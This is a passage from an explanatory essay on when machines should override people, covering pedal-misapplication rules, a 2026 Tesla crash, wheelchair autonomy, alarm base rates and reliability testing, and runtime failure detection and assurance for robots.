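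The original version applies to a passenger car without a clutch pedal that is standing still in front of a vehicle or a wall. In the test, the obstacle is 1 metre or 1.5 metres away and the driver presses the accelerator to the floor. The car passes if it doesn't hit the obstacle, or if it hits it at no more than 8 kilometres per hour and at least 30% more slowly than it would have been going without the obstacle.

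The standard permits a collision if the system cuts the car's speed by 30%, which removes about half of the impact energy. For example, a car accelerating from rest at 3 metres per second squared would reach 10.8 kilometres per hour over 1.5 metres, so the system must hold it to about 7.6 kilometres per hour.

*ペダル踏み間違い時加速抑制装置に関する国際基準（R175-01）の概要* (2026), a summary by Japan's transport ministry (MLIT), describes an amended version of the rule. The amendment adds cars that are creeping forward, as an automatic does when the driver releases the brake. The requirement for these cars is weaker: they must either avoid the obstacle or start suppressing acceleration no later than the moment of impact. The amendment also adds pedestrians as obstacles and extends the rule to trucks of up to 3.5 tonnes.

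Japan is making these systems compulsory in stages. MLIT requires the original version in new models from September 2028, and in new imported models a year later. The amended version applies to new models from September 2030 and to models already in production from September 2032. South Korea plans a similar requirement from 2029, according to Asia Business Daily's *Mandatory Pedal Misoperation Prevention Devices for New Cars Starting in 2029*.

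The driver can override the system by switching it off, in which case the car must display that it is off, and the regulation sets conditions for when it comes back on. The driver can also behave in a way that suggests the acceleration is intentional. Japan Today's *All cars in Japan to have systems preventing accidents* explains that the systems reduce sudden acceleration unless the driver has, for instance, recently pressed the brake, used a turn signal or started uphill. Such signs can't always be enough, because the official test of a stationary car begins with the brake on, and a car that treated any recent braking as proof of intent would fail it.

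These conditions make a wrongful override unlikely and its consequences usually minor. Hardly anyone has a good reason to floor the accelerator a metre from a wall, and if the system wrongly blocks a driver, the car normally just stays where it is. An exception would be a driver trapped on a level crossing behind a stopped car, who might rightly prefer pushing it forward to waiting for the train, and would have no time to look for the off switch.

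### The 2026 crash in Katy, Texas

A car at speed is a harder case, because drivers also press the accelerator to overrule assistance systems that are going too slowly. On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 was travelling along a residential street with a 30 mph speed limit in Katy, Texas. According to the preliminary findings in the NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), the driver had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a level 2 system, which leaves the driver fully responsible. The driver then overrode it by pressing the accelerator to 100%.

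The street ended at a junction where traffic had to turn right. The car went straight on, left the road and hit a house at more than 70 mph. A person inside the house died, and the driver had minor injuries. The NTSB has not determined the probable cause and has not said in its preliminary findings why the driver pressed the pedal.

Here a person overrode the machine, which most driver-assistance systems allow. The UN regulation would not have required anything else, even in a country that applied it, because it covers only cars that are stationary or creeping. At this speed, a machine would also have to intervene well before the house was 1.5 metres away to have more than a slight effect, because a car braking at 8 metres per second squared needs about 11 metres to stop from 30 mph and about 61 metres from 70 mph.

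A designer could have the car limit its acceleration when it is far above the speed limit on a street that is about to end. But pressing the accelerator fully is normal on a motorway slip road, and a car that ignored it there could leave the driver merging dangerously slowly. The car would have to use its map and its reading of the speed limit to tell these situations apart. It would also have to deal with the rare driver who is speeding for a good reason, perhaps to escape an attacker. Even that driver has a weaker claim to override the car when other people are at risk, as the person in the house was.

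### The wheelchair that will not go where its user points it

Some robotic wheelchairs steer around obstacles for users who find precise steering difficult. In a crowded room, the software may stop the chair or turn it away from where the user wants to go. The usual remedy is a manual override that temporarily disables the safety functions, so the user must give up protection where a collision is most likely in order to move.

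A wheelchair user may meet the chair's limits many times a day, while an airline pilot may never reach the limits of the flight envelope in a whole career. Each intervention by the chair may be harmless by the standards of an aircraft or a car, but it can still restrict what the user does. If the chair stops short of a table because it treats the table as an obstacle, she can't join the people sitting there, and she may not be able to get up and walk over. A calculation of expected harm that counts only collisions would ignore this loss of freedom and make the chair intervene far too often.

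One alternative is a dial with which the user sets how much the chair guides itself, from fully manual to fully automatic. Another is a chair that detects when it is stuck and hands control to the user, so that she doesn't have to take it back. A designer could also make the limits stricter where the danger is greater. Bumping a table at walking pace does little damage, so the chair could slow down there and let the user keep going, while a flight of stairs might justify stopping the chair completely.

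## How reliable detection must be before a machine acts on it

A wheelchair that stops for stairs has to tell a staircase from a striped carpet. If its maker advertises a stair detector that is 99.9% accurate, a buyer still can't tell how often the chair will stop unnecessarily or keep moving towards real stairs. Accuracy is the share of judgements that are correct, and when danger is rare, nearly all judgements concern safe situations. If stairs are present in one judgement in 100,000, a detector that never reports stairs is 99.999% accurate.

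Metz (1979), in *Applications of ROC Analysis in Diagnostic Image Evaluation*, discussed this weakness in medical imaging. He also saw limits in describing a test by a single pair of figures, one for how often it finds a disease and one for how often it clears a healthy patient.

### How often an alarm is true

The probability that an alarm is true depends on the base rate, b, and on two properties of the detector. The hit rate, h, is the share of dangers that set off the alarm, and the false-alarm rate, f, is the share of safe situations that set it off. Bayes' rule combines them:

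P(danger, given an alarm) = b · h / (b · h + (1 − b) · f)

The top line is the rate of true alarms, and the bottom line is the rate of all alarms.

Suppose danger is present in 1 of 100,000 judgements, and a detector catches 99% of dangers and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of safe situations. In ten million judgements, it catches 99 of the 100 dangers and raises about 10,000 false alarms, so only about 1% of its alarms are true. Catching the one missed danger would barely change that percentage. For half the alarms to be true, there could be only about 99 false ones, so the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 100,000.

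Counting cases in this way is easier than using the formula. *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) describes an experiment in which 48 physicians worked out how likely a patient with a positive test was to be ill. They were right in 10% of cases when the figures were given as probabilities and in 46% when they were given as counts.

Parasuraman, Hansman and Bussolari (2002), in *Framework for Evaluation of Human-System Issues with ASDE-X*, applied the rule to airport runways. US airports with control towers had about five runway incursions, in which something is on a runway when it shouldn't be, per million takeoffs and landings. A warning system that missed one danger in 1,000 and raised a false alarm in one safe operation in 1,000 would produce 1,005 alerts per million operations, of which five would be true. Even with a tenth as many false alarms, 100 of its 105 alerts would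 be false. Roads have the same problem. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, showed that few collision warnings would be true even with a sensitive detector, because collisions are so rare. Data from ordinary driving later confirmed this, according to Song and Wolfe (2026), in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*

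The base rate depends on what counts as danger. Between 1997 and 2000 there were 1,369 runway incursions at these airports, but only three led to accidents. An alert can correctly report an incursion that would have ended harmlessly. A designer who wants the machine to act should therefore use the base rate of the harm the action would prevent.

The reliability a detector needs also depends on what counts as a judgement. A detector that checks for danger ten times a second makes 36,000 judgements an hour. If its errors occurred at random, a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 judgements would produce a false alarm about every three hours. A rate per hour or per kilometre is harder to misread than a rate per judgement.

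### The probability at which acting is worthwhile

Whether 1% is too low depends on what the machine does with the alarm. LookOut's threshold for opening a calendar applies here too. If q is the probability of danger, the machine should intervene when

q > F / (F + M)

F is the extra harm a false intervention does compared with leaving a safe situation alone. M is the part of the harm from a missed danger that intervening would have prevented. If braking prevents only half the harm of a crash, M is half the harm of the crash.

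Combining the threshold with Bayes' rule shows how good the detector has to be:

h / f > (F / M) · (1 − b) / b

Suppose a needless emergency stop does a twentieth as much harm as failing to stop for a real danger. The car should then brake when q, the probability that the danger is real, is above 1/21, or about 5%. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, an alarm meets that threshold only if the detector is about 5,000 times as likely to raise it in danger as in safety. The example detector is only 990 times as likely, so the car should not brake on its alarms. Its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 5,000.

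The same detector might be good enough for a train. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) points out that a false alarm on a train may cause only unnecessary braking and a delay. No other train is following a few metres behind, as a car may be on a motorway.

### One detector, three thresholds

Most detectors compute a score and sound an alarm when it reaches a threshold that the designer chooses. Lowering the threshold catches more dangers but also causes more false alarms. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. A better detector has a higher curve, while changing the threshold only selects a different point on the same curve.

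Signal detection theory measures the quality of the detector separately from the setting. In its simplest version, the scores of safe and dangerous situations follow two bell curves of equal width, and the distance between their centres, in standard deviations, is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the centre of a bell curve. For the example detector, d′ is 2.33 + 3.09, or about 5.4, which is very good.

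Suppose a car can respond to a dangerous lane change with a warning, with soft protection, which stiffens the wheel, or with hard protection, which cancels the driver's steering. In Inagaki and Sheridan's model, all three have the detector's error rates. In this example, they prevent 70%, 85% and 100% of the accidents the car detects, respectively. An accident counts as 100 units of harm, a false warning as 0.1, a needlessly stiff wheel as 0.5 and needlessly cancelled steering as 5.

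Each response should be compared with the next gentler one. Moving from soft to hard protection prevents another 15% of accidents, so M is 15. It also increases the harm from each error by 4.5, so F is 4.5. The threshold is F/(F + M), which is 4.5/19.5, or 23%. The table gives the results for a base rate of 1 in 100,000 and scores that follow the bell curves.

| Response | Probability of danger needed | Safe situations that reach this level | Dangers that reach this level | True alarms at this level or above |
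| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warning | 0.14% | 1 in 6,900 | 96% | 6% |
| Soft protection | 2.6% | 1 in 64,000 | 89% | 36% |
| Hard protection | 23% | 1 in 500,000 | 79% | 80% |

The values in the last column are higher than those in the first because the threshold applies to the weakest alarm at each level, and most true alarms are stronger.

A designer who compared hard protection only with doing nothing would get a threshold of 5/105, or about 5%. The car would then cancel the driver's steering in many situations where stiffening the wheel would be better.

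Parasuraman and Hancock proposed equations for setting a detector so that a chosen share of its alarms is true. The runway paper gives 80% as an example but adds that this can mean missing too many dangers. In the table, an 80% share means that 21% of dangers don't trigger hard protection. About half of those still trigger soft protection, but a machine with only one response would have no backup for them.

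The bell curves are the weakest part of this calculation. A designer can check their shape where there is plenty of data, but hard protection depends on scores so high that only one safe situation in 500,000 should reach them. Glare, a tow truck carrying a car or a figure painted on a van might produce such scores far more often than the curve predicts.

### Waiting for better evidence

Waiting for more information reduces false alarms but leaves less time to act. In *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids*, Jones calls this a fundamental trade-off in collision warning systems.

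Suppose a car has a million encounters with other vehicles, ten of them dangerous, and detects 99% of the dangers whether it decides early or late. If it decides early, it brakes for one safe encounter in 1,000 and prevents an accident in 98% of the dangerous encounters it detects. If it decides late, it brakes for only one safe encounter in 100,000 but prevents an accident in only 70% of the dangerous encounters it detects. Deciding early therefore prevents about 2.8 more accidents but makes the car brake needlessly 990 more times. It is worthwhile only if an accident is more than about 360 times as bad as one instance of needless braking.

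In *Collision alerting system evaluation methodology for ground vehicles*, Kuchar (1997) used a "System Operating Characteristic" curve, which plots successful alerts against unnecessary ones, based on a model of the sensors, the vehicle and the person's response. A correct alert that comes too late to prevent the collision counts as a failure on this curve, even though an ROC curve would count it as a detection.

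In Kuchar's example of a rear-end collision warning, the expected sensor errors made little difference to the results. The main problem was uncertainty about how long the driver would take to respond. A more accurate radar may therefore improve such a system very little.

Earlier warnings help people react sooner. Song and Wolfe showed 46 young drivers short dashcam clips and asked them to press a key for the side on which a hazard appeared. When a beep sounded half a second before the hazard began, the drivers responded an average of 77 milliseconds after the hazard began, compared with 289 milliseconds when the beep and hazard began together. The early beep lowered their accuracy by about three percentage points. Every clip contained a hazard, so the experiment did not measure the effect of the false alarms that early warnings would bring on a road.

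The choice of when to act also determines which kind of error the designer controls. Winder and Kuchar (2000), in *Generalized Philosophy of Alerting with Applications for Parallel Approach Collision Prevention*, compared three systems for aircraft landing side by side on parallel runways. One alerts a controller when an aircraft strays into a forbidden strip between the two approach paths, whether or not it endangers another aircraft. Another alerts the pilots when it predicts a near collision. The third keeps calculating the probability of a collision if the threatened aircraft tries to escape by climbing and turning away, and alerts only when that probability reaches 0.001.

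The third system, like Auto GCAS, waits for the last safe moment. It holds the risk of the escape at a set level, but Winder and Kuchar point out that it gives up direct control over false alarms. If the runways are close together, the escape can become barely safe while both aircraft are flying correctly. This happens less with an F-16 because its pilot has normally pulled up by then.

*Hazard Avoidance Alerting with Markov Decision Processes* (Winder and Kuchar, 2004) describes a later design that uses the kind of planning Friday used for meetings. Such a planner compares acting now with acting a moment later, when the evidence will be better but the chance to act may be worse.

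Designers can sometimes gain time without changing the detector. Parasuraman and colleagues doubt that any system can prevent every runway collision, because an aircraft waiting beside a runway can roll onto it within seconds. They suggest making aircraft wait further back if there is room.

### How people respond to unreliable alarms

In the table, a warning is worthwhile even though 94% of warnings are false. This assumes that 70% of drivers would still heed it, which is doubtful. If only 5% did, M would fall from 70 to 5 and the threshold would rise from 0.14% to 2%. Even if each false alarm does little harm, frequent false alarms can therefore make a warning useless by leading drivers to ignore it.

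After false alarms, people may start to ignore an alarm or turn it off, which psychologists call the "cry-wolf effect". In 2006, controllers at Los Angeles International Airport turned off the sound of a radar alert after a false alarm. Two days later, a turboprop taking off narrowly missed a regional jet.

Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005), in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, studied the effect with 39 student pilots. Each flew a simulated drone, searched the ground for targets and watched gauges for ten system failures. One group had no alarm, one had a perfect alarm, and two had alarms that were 60% reliable. One of the 60% reliable alarms gave three false alarms and missed one failure, while the other gave one false alarm and missed three failures.

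When the pilots had little else to do, every group caught every failure. The table shows the results when they were busy inspecting a target.

| Alarm | Failures detected | Average response time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 92% | 11.5 s |
| Perfect | 100% | 4.8 s |
| Mostly false alarms | 42% | 23.3 s |
| Mostly misses | 58% | 14.8 s |

Busy pilots with either unreliable alarm did worse than those with none. Eye tracking helps to explain why. Pilots who got more false alarms took 16 seconds to look at the gauges after an alarm, compared with 4.5 seconds for those with the perfect alarm. They then spent several more seconds checking whether the alarm was true. Pilots whose alarm tended to miss failures looked promptly when it sounded, but they spent more time watching the gauges when it was silent and tended to find fewer targets on the ground. The groups were small and each pilot had only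 ten failures, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap between 92% and 42% is large.

Schuler combined 22 studies in which people did two tasks at once with the help of an imperfect aid. When the share of true alarms rose by ten percentage points, people obeyed without checking about seven points more often. Once about 70% of alarms were true, people were more likely to obey an alarm without checking it than to check it. The 70% figure is approximate because only three of the studies measured how often people checked alarms.

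Schuler also describes an earlier synthesis by Wickens and Dixon (2007), which found that an aid needs to be about 70% reliable before its benefits outweigh the harm from its errors. Below that, people may do worse than with no aid. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* puts the threshold at 70–75% and notes that people often use a poor aid anyway to save effort for other tasks.

The threshold is an average across experiments, and unreliable warnings can still help. Song and Wolfe cite driving simulator studies in which warnings made drivers brake sooner, even though more than 20% of the warnings were false. The harm from false alarms may depend on how easily people can recognise them. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* notes that most studies used difficult detection tasks, and that one study in which the errors were obvious found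 that misses and false alarms damaged trust about equally.

People are less likely to ignore alarms they can check. In experiments by Manzey and colleagues that Schuler describes, participants ran a simulated chemical plant with alarms that were true 10% to 90% of the time. When participants couldn't check the alarms, many ignored nearly all of them if half or fewer were true. When they could check, this largely stopped, except with the least reliable alarms. Telling people what share of alarms are true may also help. In one study, people who knew this share for an aid used it more appropriately, whereas in another, people who knew an aid's hit rate did no better.

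### Why 70% reliability does not justify an override

In these experiments the aid advised a person, who could look at the gauges and disregard it. Its errors did harm only when they got past the person or distracted him. When a machine overrides someone, every false detection becomes an action, and under hard protection nobody can stop it. This research therefore does not show that a detector may take control once it is 70% reliable.

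Failures were also far more common in the laboratory than they are in actual use. Even the alarm that delayed Wickens and Dixon's pilots for so long was correct at least two times in three. Suppose a detector catches 70% of dangers and correctly identifies 70% of safe situations, but only one situation in 100,000 is dangerous. Only about one alarm in 43,000 would then be correct, so an override based on the detector would almost always be wrong.

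If 70% is the share of alarms that are true, it may still be too low or higher than necessary. In the lane-change example, hard protection is justified at 23%. If a false override were three times as harmful as a miss, because it could steer a healthy aircraft into the ground, the threshold would be 75%.

A designer can't assume that asking for a person's approval will remove most false interventions. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, people followed an automated adviser 75% of the time when its advice was right and 68% of the time when it was wrong. This is a reason to measure how well people check a detector's decisions, but poor checking doesn't make the detector itself more reliable.

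### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose a regulator requires a false-intervention rate below 1 in 100,000. If the true rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability of seeing no false interventions in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a rate with 95% confidence, this probability must be no more than 0.05. For small p, that gives

p ≈ 3 / n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 therefore takes about 300,000 trials without a single false intervention. If there is one, the total needed rises to about 474,000.

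The 95% is the chance that a detector whose true rate was exactly 1 in 100,000 would fail the test. A detector ten times better would still fail the test about 26% of the time.

LeClair and colleagues flew with ground collision software for 61 hours. Even with no errors, that much flying could establish only that the error rate was below about one every 20 hours. Proving that the software met their proposed limit for dangerous errors en route, one per 100,000 hours, would take 300,000 hours of flying without such an error.

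The trials must also be independent and resemble real use. A detector that makes ten judgements a second makes 300,000 in a little over eight hours, but eight hours on one sunny motorway is closer to one long trial than to 300,000 separate ones. Testers should count separate encounters, spread over the weather, places and people that the machine will meet. Results from an older version of the software are weaker evidence for a new version, which may make different mistakes.

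False interventions are hard to count because, as Winder and Kuchar point out, nobody can observe what would have happened if the machine had not acted. One solution is to run the detector in the background and record when it would have acted, while the person stays in control. This is also safer, but it can't show how people would react to a real intervention.

Someone must also decide which alarms were false. Air traffic rules define a conflict as two aircraft within five nautical miles of each other, so an alert at 4.9 miles is correct and one at 5.1 miles is false, although the danger is almost the same. The runway paper describes a "fuzzy" version of signal detection theory that counts dangers and alarms by degree. If a situation has a danger of 0.8 and the detector responds with 0.9, this counts as 0.8 of a hit and 0.1 of a false alarm. This scoring is fairer, but the designer has to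 choose how danger varies with distance, and that choice affects the score.

The absence of false interventions doesn't show how many dangers a detector misses, since a detector that is switched off also makes no false interventions. To show that a detector misses fewer than 1% of dangers, testers need to see it catch about 300 without a miss. If 1 in 100,000 judgements in ordinary use involves a danger, encountering that many would take about 30 million judgements. Testers therefore have to stage or simulate most of the dangers, and the detector may do better with a foam car on a test track than with a real one at dusk.

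### When duplicate sensors fail together

Requiring two sensors to signal danger before the machine acts could reduce the testing needed, if their errors are independent. If each sensor raises a false alarm once in 1,000 safe situations, both will do so together once in a million. Testers would need only about 3,000 trials of each sensor without a false alarm to support the 1-in-1,000 rate, and could then multiply the two rates.

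The multiplication fails if the sensors share a cause of error. Suppose that 5% of each sensor's false alarms come from something that affects both, such as low sun shining into two cameras. The joint rate is then

0.05 × 0.001 + (0.95 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.00005

or about 1 in 20,000, which is 50 times worse than the independent calculation suggests. Nearly all of it comes from the shared cause. A third camera pointing the same way would hardly help. To reach 1 in 100,000, the shared cause would have to account for less than about 1% of each camera's false alarms.

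Ice was a shared cause of failure on Air France 447, where it blocked the airspeed probes. Identical sensors are especially vulnerable to shared causes because they tend to fail in the same conditions. A camera and a radar have fewer weaknesses in common, though they may still share a power supply, a faulty map or the software that compares their readings. On Qantas 72, only one of three units was faulty, but all the readings went through the same flawed filter.

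The problem also affects a machine that checks both the driver and the road. If a driver doesn't intend to change lanes and the next lane is clear, protection activates only if the car misjudges both. Inagaki and Sheridan consider this negligible if the errors are independent. With a 5% chance of misjudging the driver and a 2% chance of misjudging the road, both errors would occur together 0.1% of the time. But if the same glare affects both the cabin and road cameras, they could occur together up to 2% of the time.

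Requiring two sensors to agree also makes misses more likely. If each sensor independently detects 99% of dangers, both will detect only about 98% of them. Acting when either sensor reports danger reduces misses but nearly doubles false alarms.

Designers can look for causes that would make both sensors give a false alarm at once by studying the system and by testing it in glare, in ice and during a power failure. These methods can miss causes that no one has thought of. To show a joint false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 without assuming that the sensors fail independently, testers still have to run them together for about 300,000 trials without a joint false alarm.

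## What anomaly detectors can and cannot establish

Tests show how often a detector is wrong, but the kind of mistake it makes depends on what it measures. A detector infers a problem indirectly, from a disagreement between sensors, a departure from expected motion, an unfamiliar image or a likeness to earlier failures. It can therefore raise a false alarm when one of these signs appears in normal operation, or miss a problem that produces none of them.

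### Checks on sensors and motion

The simplest detector compares sensors that measure the same quantity, as the drone over the pylons does with its two satellite receivers. It misses any error that the sensors share.

A physical model can take the place of the second sensor. From the drone's last position, speed and commands, software predicts where the drone should be now and compares this with the new reading:

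residual = |measured position − predicted position|

A drone flying at 10 metres per second should move 5 metres in half a second. If the receiver reports a move of 35 metres, the residual is 30 metres and the receiver is probably at fault. A slow drift is harder to catch. Suppose the alarm limit is 1 metre, each prediction starts from the last reported position, and the receiver drifts by 10 centimetres every half second. Every residual is well below the limit, but after five minutes the reported position is wrong by 60 metres.

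The model can also be wrong while the sensor is right, for example when a gust pushes the drone off its predicted path. The designer has to set the limit above the effect of ordinary gusts, so smaller faults go unnoticed.

### Unfamiliar inputs

Engineers have no equation that predicts what a camera should see in a kitchen, so they train image anomaly detectors on examples. One method, random network distillation, uses two neural networks. The first has fixed random weights, and engineers train the second to reproduce the first's output, using only data from successful runs. The two outputs nearly match on familiar images but diverge on unfamiliar ones, and the size of the gap is the anomaly score.

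An unfamiliar scene doesn't always lead to failure. A robot may stack blocks of a new size without trouble, or drop one in a scene it has met many times. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds a second score, which samples many possible next moves from the robot's controller and measures how scattered they are. Moves count as fairly certain if they cluster into a few clear options, such as passing an obstacle on the left or the right, and as uncertain if they are spread widely.

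The tests covered three simulated tasks and two real ones, including folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair. They included changed objects and starting positions to provoke failures. The table shows averages over the five tasks. The strict setting uses one threshold for a whole run, and the loose one uses a separate threshold for each moment.

| Alarm sounds when | Setting | Failures detected | Successful runs flagged | Average time of alarm, as a share of the longest run |
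| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both scores are high | Strict | 59% | 13% | 45% |
| Both scores are high | Loose | 91% | 35% | 30% |
| Either score is high | Strict | 93% | 57% | 20% |
| Either score is high | Loose | 100% | 95% | 2% |

Requiring both scores with the loose setting gave the best balance of accuracy and speed, but it still flagged a third of the successful runs. If only one run in 100 failed, about 97% of the alarms would be false. That rate may be tolerable if an alarm only makes a robot arm pause, but it is far too high for overriding a person.

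### Monitors that learn from failures

A detector can also learn from failed runs. *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) presents one for vision-language-action models, which control a robot directly from camera images and a written instruction. The detector computes a failure score at each moment from the model's internal activations.

The detector's performance was measured by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that it gives a randomly chosen failure a higher score than a randomly chosen success. Guessing gives 50%. On a real robot arm with 13 tasks, the best version reached 87% on tasks it had trained on and 64% on new ones. Some of what it learned about failure was evidently specific to the training tasks, so it may miss failures that look different from those in its training.

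Such results are easy to inflate by accident. In one of the simulators, successful runs ended early while failed runs continued to the time limit, so a detector that only measured elapsed time would have appeared perfect. Gu and colleagues corrected for this by comparing runs of the same task at the same length.

Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) also point out in *FailureSpot* that SAFE's training labels every moment of a failed run as a failure, including the part before anything went wrong. They first trained their own detector on signs such as frozen or erratic movement, then on a small share of runs in which they had marked when the trouble began. For one robot model on new tasks, a version of their detector reached an AUC of 91% for individual moments, compared with 77% for a version of SAFE. For another model, OpenVLA, the same version of their detector reached only 63%, and it did no better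 than guessing at telling failed runs from successful ones.

### What an average over thresholds hides

An AUC combines a detector's results at every possible threshold, including many that no designer would use. An override may need a false-alarm rate below 1 in 100,000. On the ROC graph, such rates occupy a strip 0.00001 wide and 1 high, so performance there can change the AUC by at most 0.00001, even if one detector catches every danger at those thresholds and another catches none.

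A detector with a higher AUC can be worse at triggering an override. Suppose detector A scores a fifth of failures higher than any success and ranks the other failures at random. Its AUC is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. Detector B ranks every failure above 90% of successes but below the remaining 10%, for an AUC of 0.9. If the false-alarm rate has to stay below 10%, detector B catches no failures, while detector A catches a fifth of them with no false alarms.

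The experiments are also too small to measure such rates directly. Gu and colleagues collected 390 successful runs on the real robot, so even one false alarm among them would mean a rate of about 1 in 400.

### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration sets a threshold from past cases so that a chosen kind of error stays below a chosen rate. Unlike the calculation with bell curves, it makes no assumption about the shape of the scores. For a failure detector, the simplest version works like this:

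1. Collect successful runs that played no part in training the detector.
2. Record the highest score in each run.
3. Choose a tolerable false-alarm rate, and set the threshold so that the matching share of runs lies at or above it.
4. In a new run, raise an alarm if the score ever exceeds the threshold.

With 99 successful runs and a tolerable rate of 5%, the threshold is the fifth-highest score. If a new successful run is like the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it lands in the top five, which has a 5% chance of happening.

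A strict limit on false alarms requires many successful runs. If the threshold is set from 99 successful runs, a new successful run has a 1 in 100 chance of scoring higher than all of them, so the threshold can't guarantee a false-alarm rate below 1%. Guaranteeing a rate of 1 in 100,000 would take 99,999 successful runs. Römer and colleagues used 50 for each simulated task and ten for each real one, and ten runs can't guarantee a rate below 1 in 11.

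The guarantee also covers only false alarms. Römer and colleagues note that limiting misses in the same way would require examples of failures, which they chose not to use because failures can be dangerous to produce and too varied to collect in full.

### A robot that asks for help

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) uses conformal calibration to decide when a robot should consult a person. In the system it describes, KnowNo, a language model proposes several actions for each instruction and gives each action a confidence score. To calibrate the system, the researchers take instructions for which the right action is known and record the model's score for that action. With 99 such instructions and a tolerable error rate of 10%, the threshold is the tenth-lowest recorded score. Given a new instruction, the robot keeps every action that reaches the threshold. If exactly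 one remains, the robot carries it out, and otherwise it asks a person.

Suppose the threshold is 0.2 and someone asks for "the mug" when there are two on the table. If the model gives 0.5 to the red mug, 0.3 to the blue one and 0.1 to a glass, both mugs remain and the robot asks which one. If it gives 0.85 to the red mug and 0.1 to the blue one, the robot fetches the red mug.

The guarantee is that the actions kept will include the right one in at least 90% of cases. This is an average over all requests, so the error rate can be higher among the actions the robot takes without asking. Suppose the robot asks for help with 80% of requests and acts alone on the other 20%. If all the errors fall among the requests it handles alone, half of those actions can be wrong and the guarantee still holds. A designer has to measure the error rate for unsupervised actions separately.

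LookOut's thresholds came from the utilities of acting and asking. KnowNo's comes from an error rate that someone has to choose, and a sensible choice depends on the same utilities. Later researchers, including Gu and colleagues and Römer and colleagues, used conformal calibration to judge whether a robot is failing during a task, rather than which task the person meant.

### When the new case is unlike the old ones

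The ranking argument works only if the new case could just as well have been one of the calibration cases. Anomalies rarely meet that condition, so the guarantee is weakest for the cases the detector is meant to catch.

In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested anomaly detectors on real robot arms, with thresholds meant to keep false alarms to 5%. They gave a green towel to a robot that had learned to wipe up spills with white and grey ones. They had another robot fold a towel that started out crumpled, next to a spatula it had never seen. With thresholds set under the usual conditions, most detectors performed worse in these tests, and at times they flagged nearly every successful run. Some of these alarms were arguably fair, because the robots often worked slowly or jerkily even when they succeeded.

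Recalibrating with successful runs from the changed setting helped, but a machine has no such runs when it first encounters an anomaly.

In other experiments, false alarms exceeded the chosen limit by less. When Gu and colleagues calibrated on familiar tasks and tested on new ones, this happened on three of five benchmarks. In the tests by Römer and colleagues, the strict setting flagged 13% of successful runs when both scores had to be high, although the chosen limits ranged from 1% to 10%. Their tests included changed conditions, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

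Designers can prepare a detector for some changes in advance. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) added runs with extra objects, cluttered backgrounds and reworded instructions to the training and calibration data. On a real arm, this raised the detector's F1 score, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are true, from 0.41 to 0.54 for one robot model. But more than half of the test runs failed, so a detector that always reported failure would have scored 0.73. For another model, the score rose from 0.75 to 0.81, just above the 0.77 for always reporting failure. Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that the detector may still do badly on changes the added runs don't cover, and that their method doesn't restore the formal guarantee.

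A detector can also score an unfamiliar case as normal, which is harder to notice than a false alarm. If KnowNo's language model assigns high confidence to the wrong action for an unfamiliar object, only that action passes the threshold and the robot doesn't ask for help.

### Runtime assurance

Another approach is to stop trying to recognise the abnormal and to check only whether the machine can still recover. This is called runtime assurance, and its best-known form is the simplex architecture. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* describes the parts of such a system (2021):

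- **The primary controller** does the job well, but nobody has fully verified it. It may be a neural network.
- **The backup controller** does very little, but does it reliably. In Auto GCAS, it is the roll and pull-up.
- **The monitor** checks whether the machine is about to leave the region from which the backup can still keep it safe, and a switch then gives the backup control.

*A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives the rule for switching from the primary controller to the backup. The monitor predicts the state that the primary controller's command would produce one step later. If that state is inside the recoverable region, the command goes through. Otherwise, the backup's command replaces it.

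Suppose the machine starts inside the region from which the backup can keep it safe. Any command that the monitor lets through leads to another state in that region. If the monitor blocks a command, the machine is still in the region, so the backup can keep it safe. The machine therefore stays safe whatever the primary controller does, and nobody has to find out whether a bad command came from a software bug, an unfamiliar image or an attacker.

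For a warehouse robot approaching a shelf, the recoverable region follows from its stopping distance, v²/(2a), where v is its speed and a is its deceleration. At 2 metres per second, decelerating at 1 metre per second squared, it needs 2 metres to stop. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the robot can travel 0.2 metres between checks, so the backup must brake when the shelf is 2.2 metres away.

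The proof holds only if these figures are right. If a wet floor could halve the braking, the stopping distance becomes 4 metres. If the distance sensor may also be wrong by half a metre, the backup has to brake at 4.7 metres. On a dry floor with an accurate sensor, that is 2.5 metres too early. If the primary controller plans to start braking 3 metres from the shelf, which is safe on most days, the backup will take over on every approach. A designer can reduce these needless switches by assuming better conditions, but the proof then fails on a wet floor. The proof also doesn't cover a glass door that the sensor can't detect.

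Some designs relax the need to verify the backup in advance. The computer plans a complete escape before the machine moves on, and if it can't find a new one, the machine follows the last safe one.

*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) compares forms of runtime assurance by the strength of their guarantees, the performance they give up, the computing they need and the effort of certifying them. Some filters adjust the primary controller's command instead of replacing it, but can "chatter", correcting rapidly back and forth. Blending two controllers' commands is hard to verify because control passes between them continuously. The paper favours a simplex switch where computing power and time are short.

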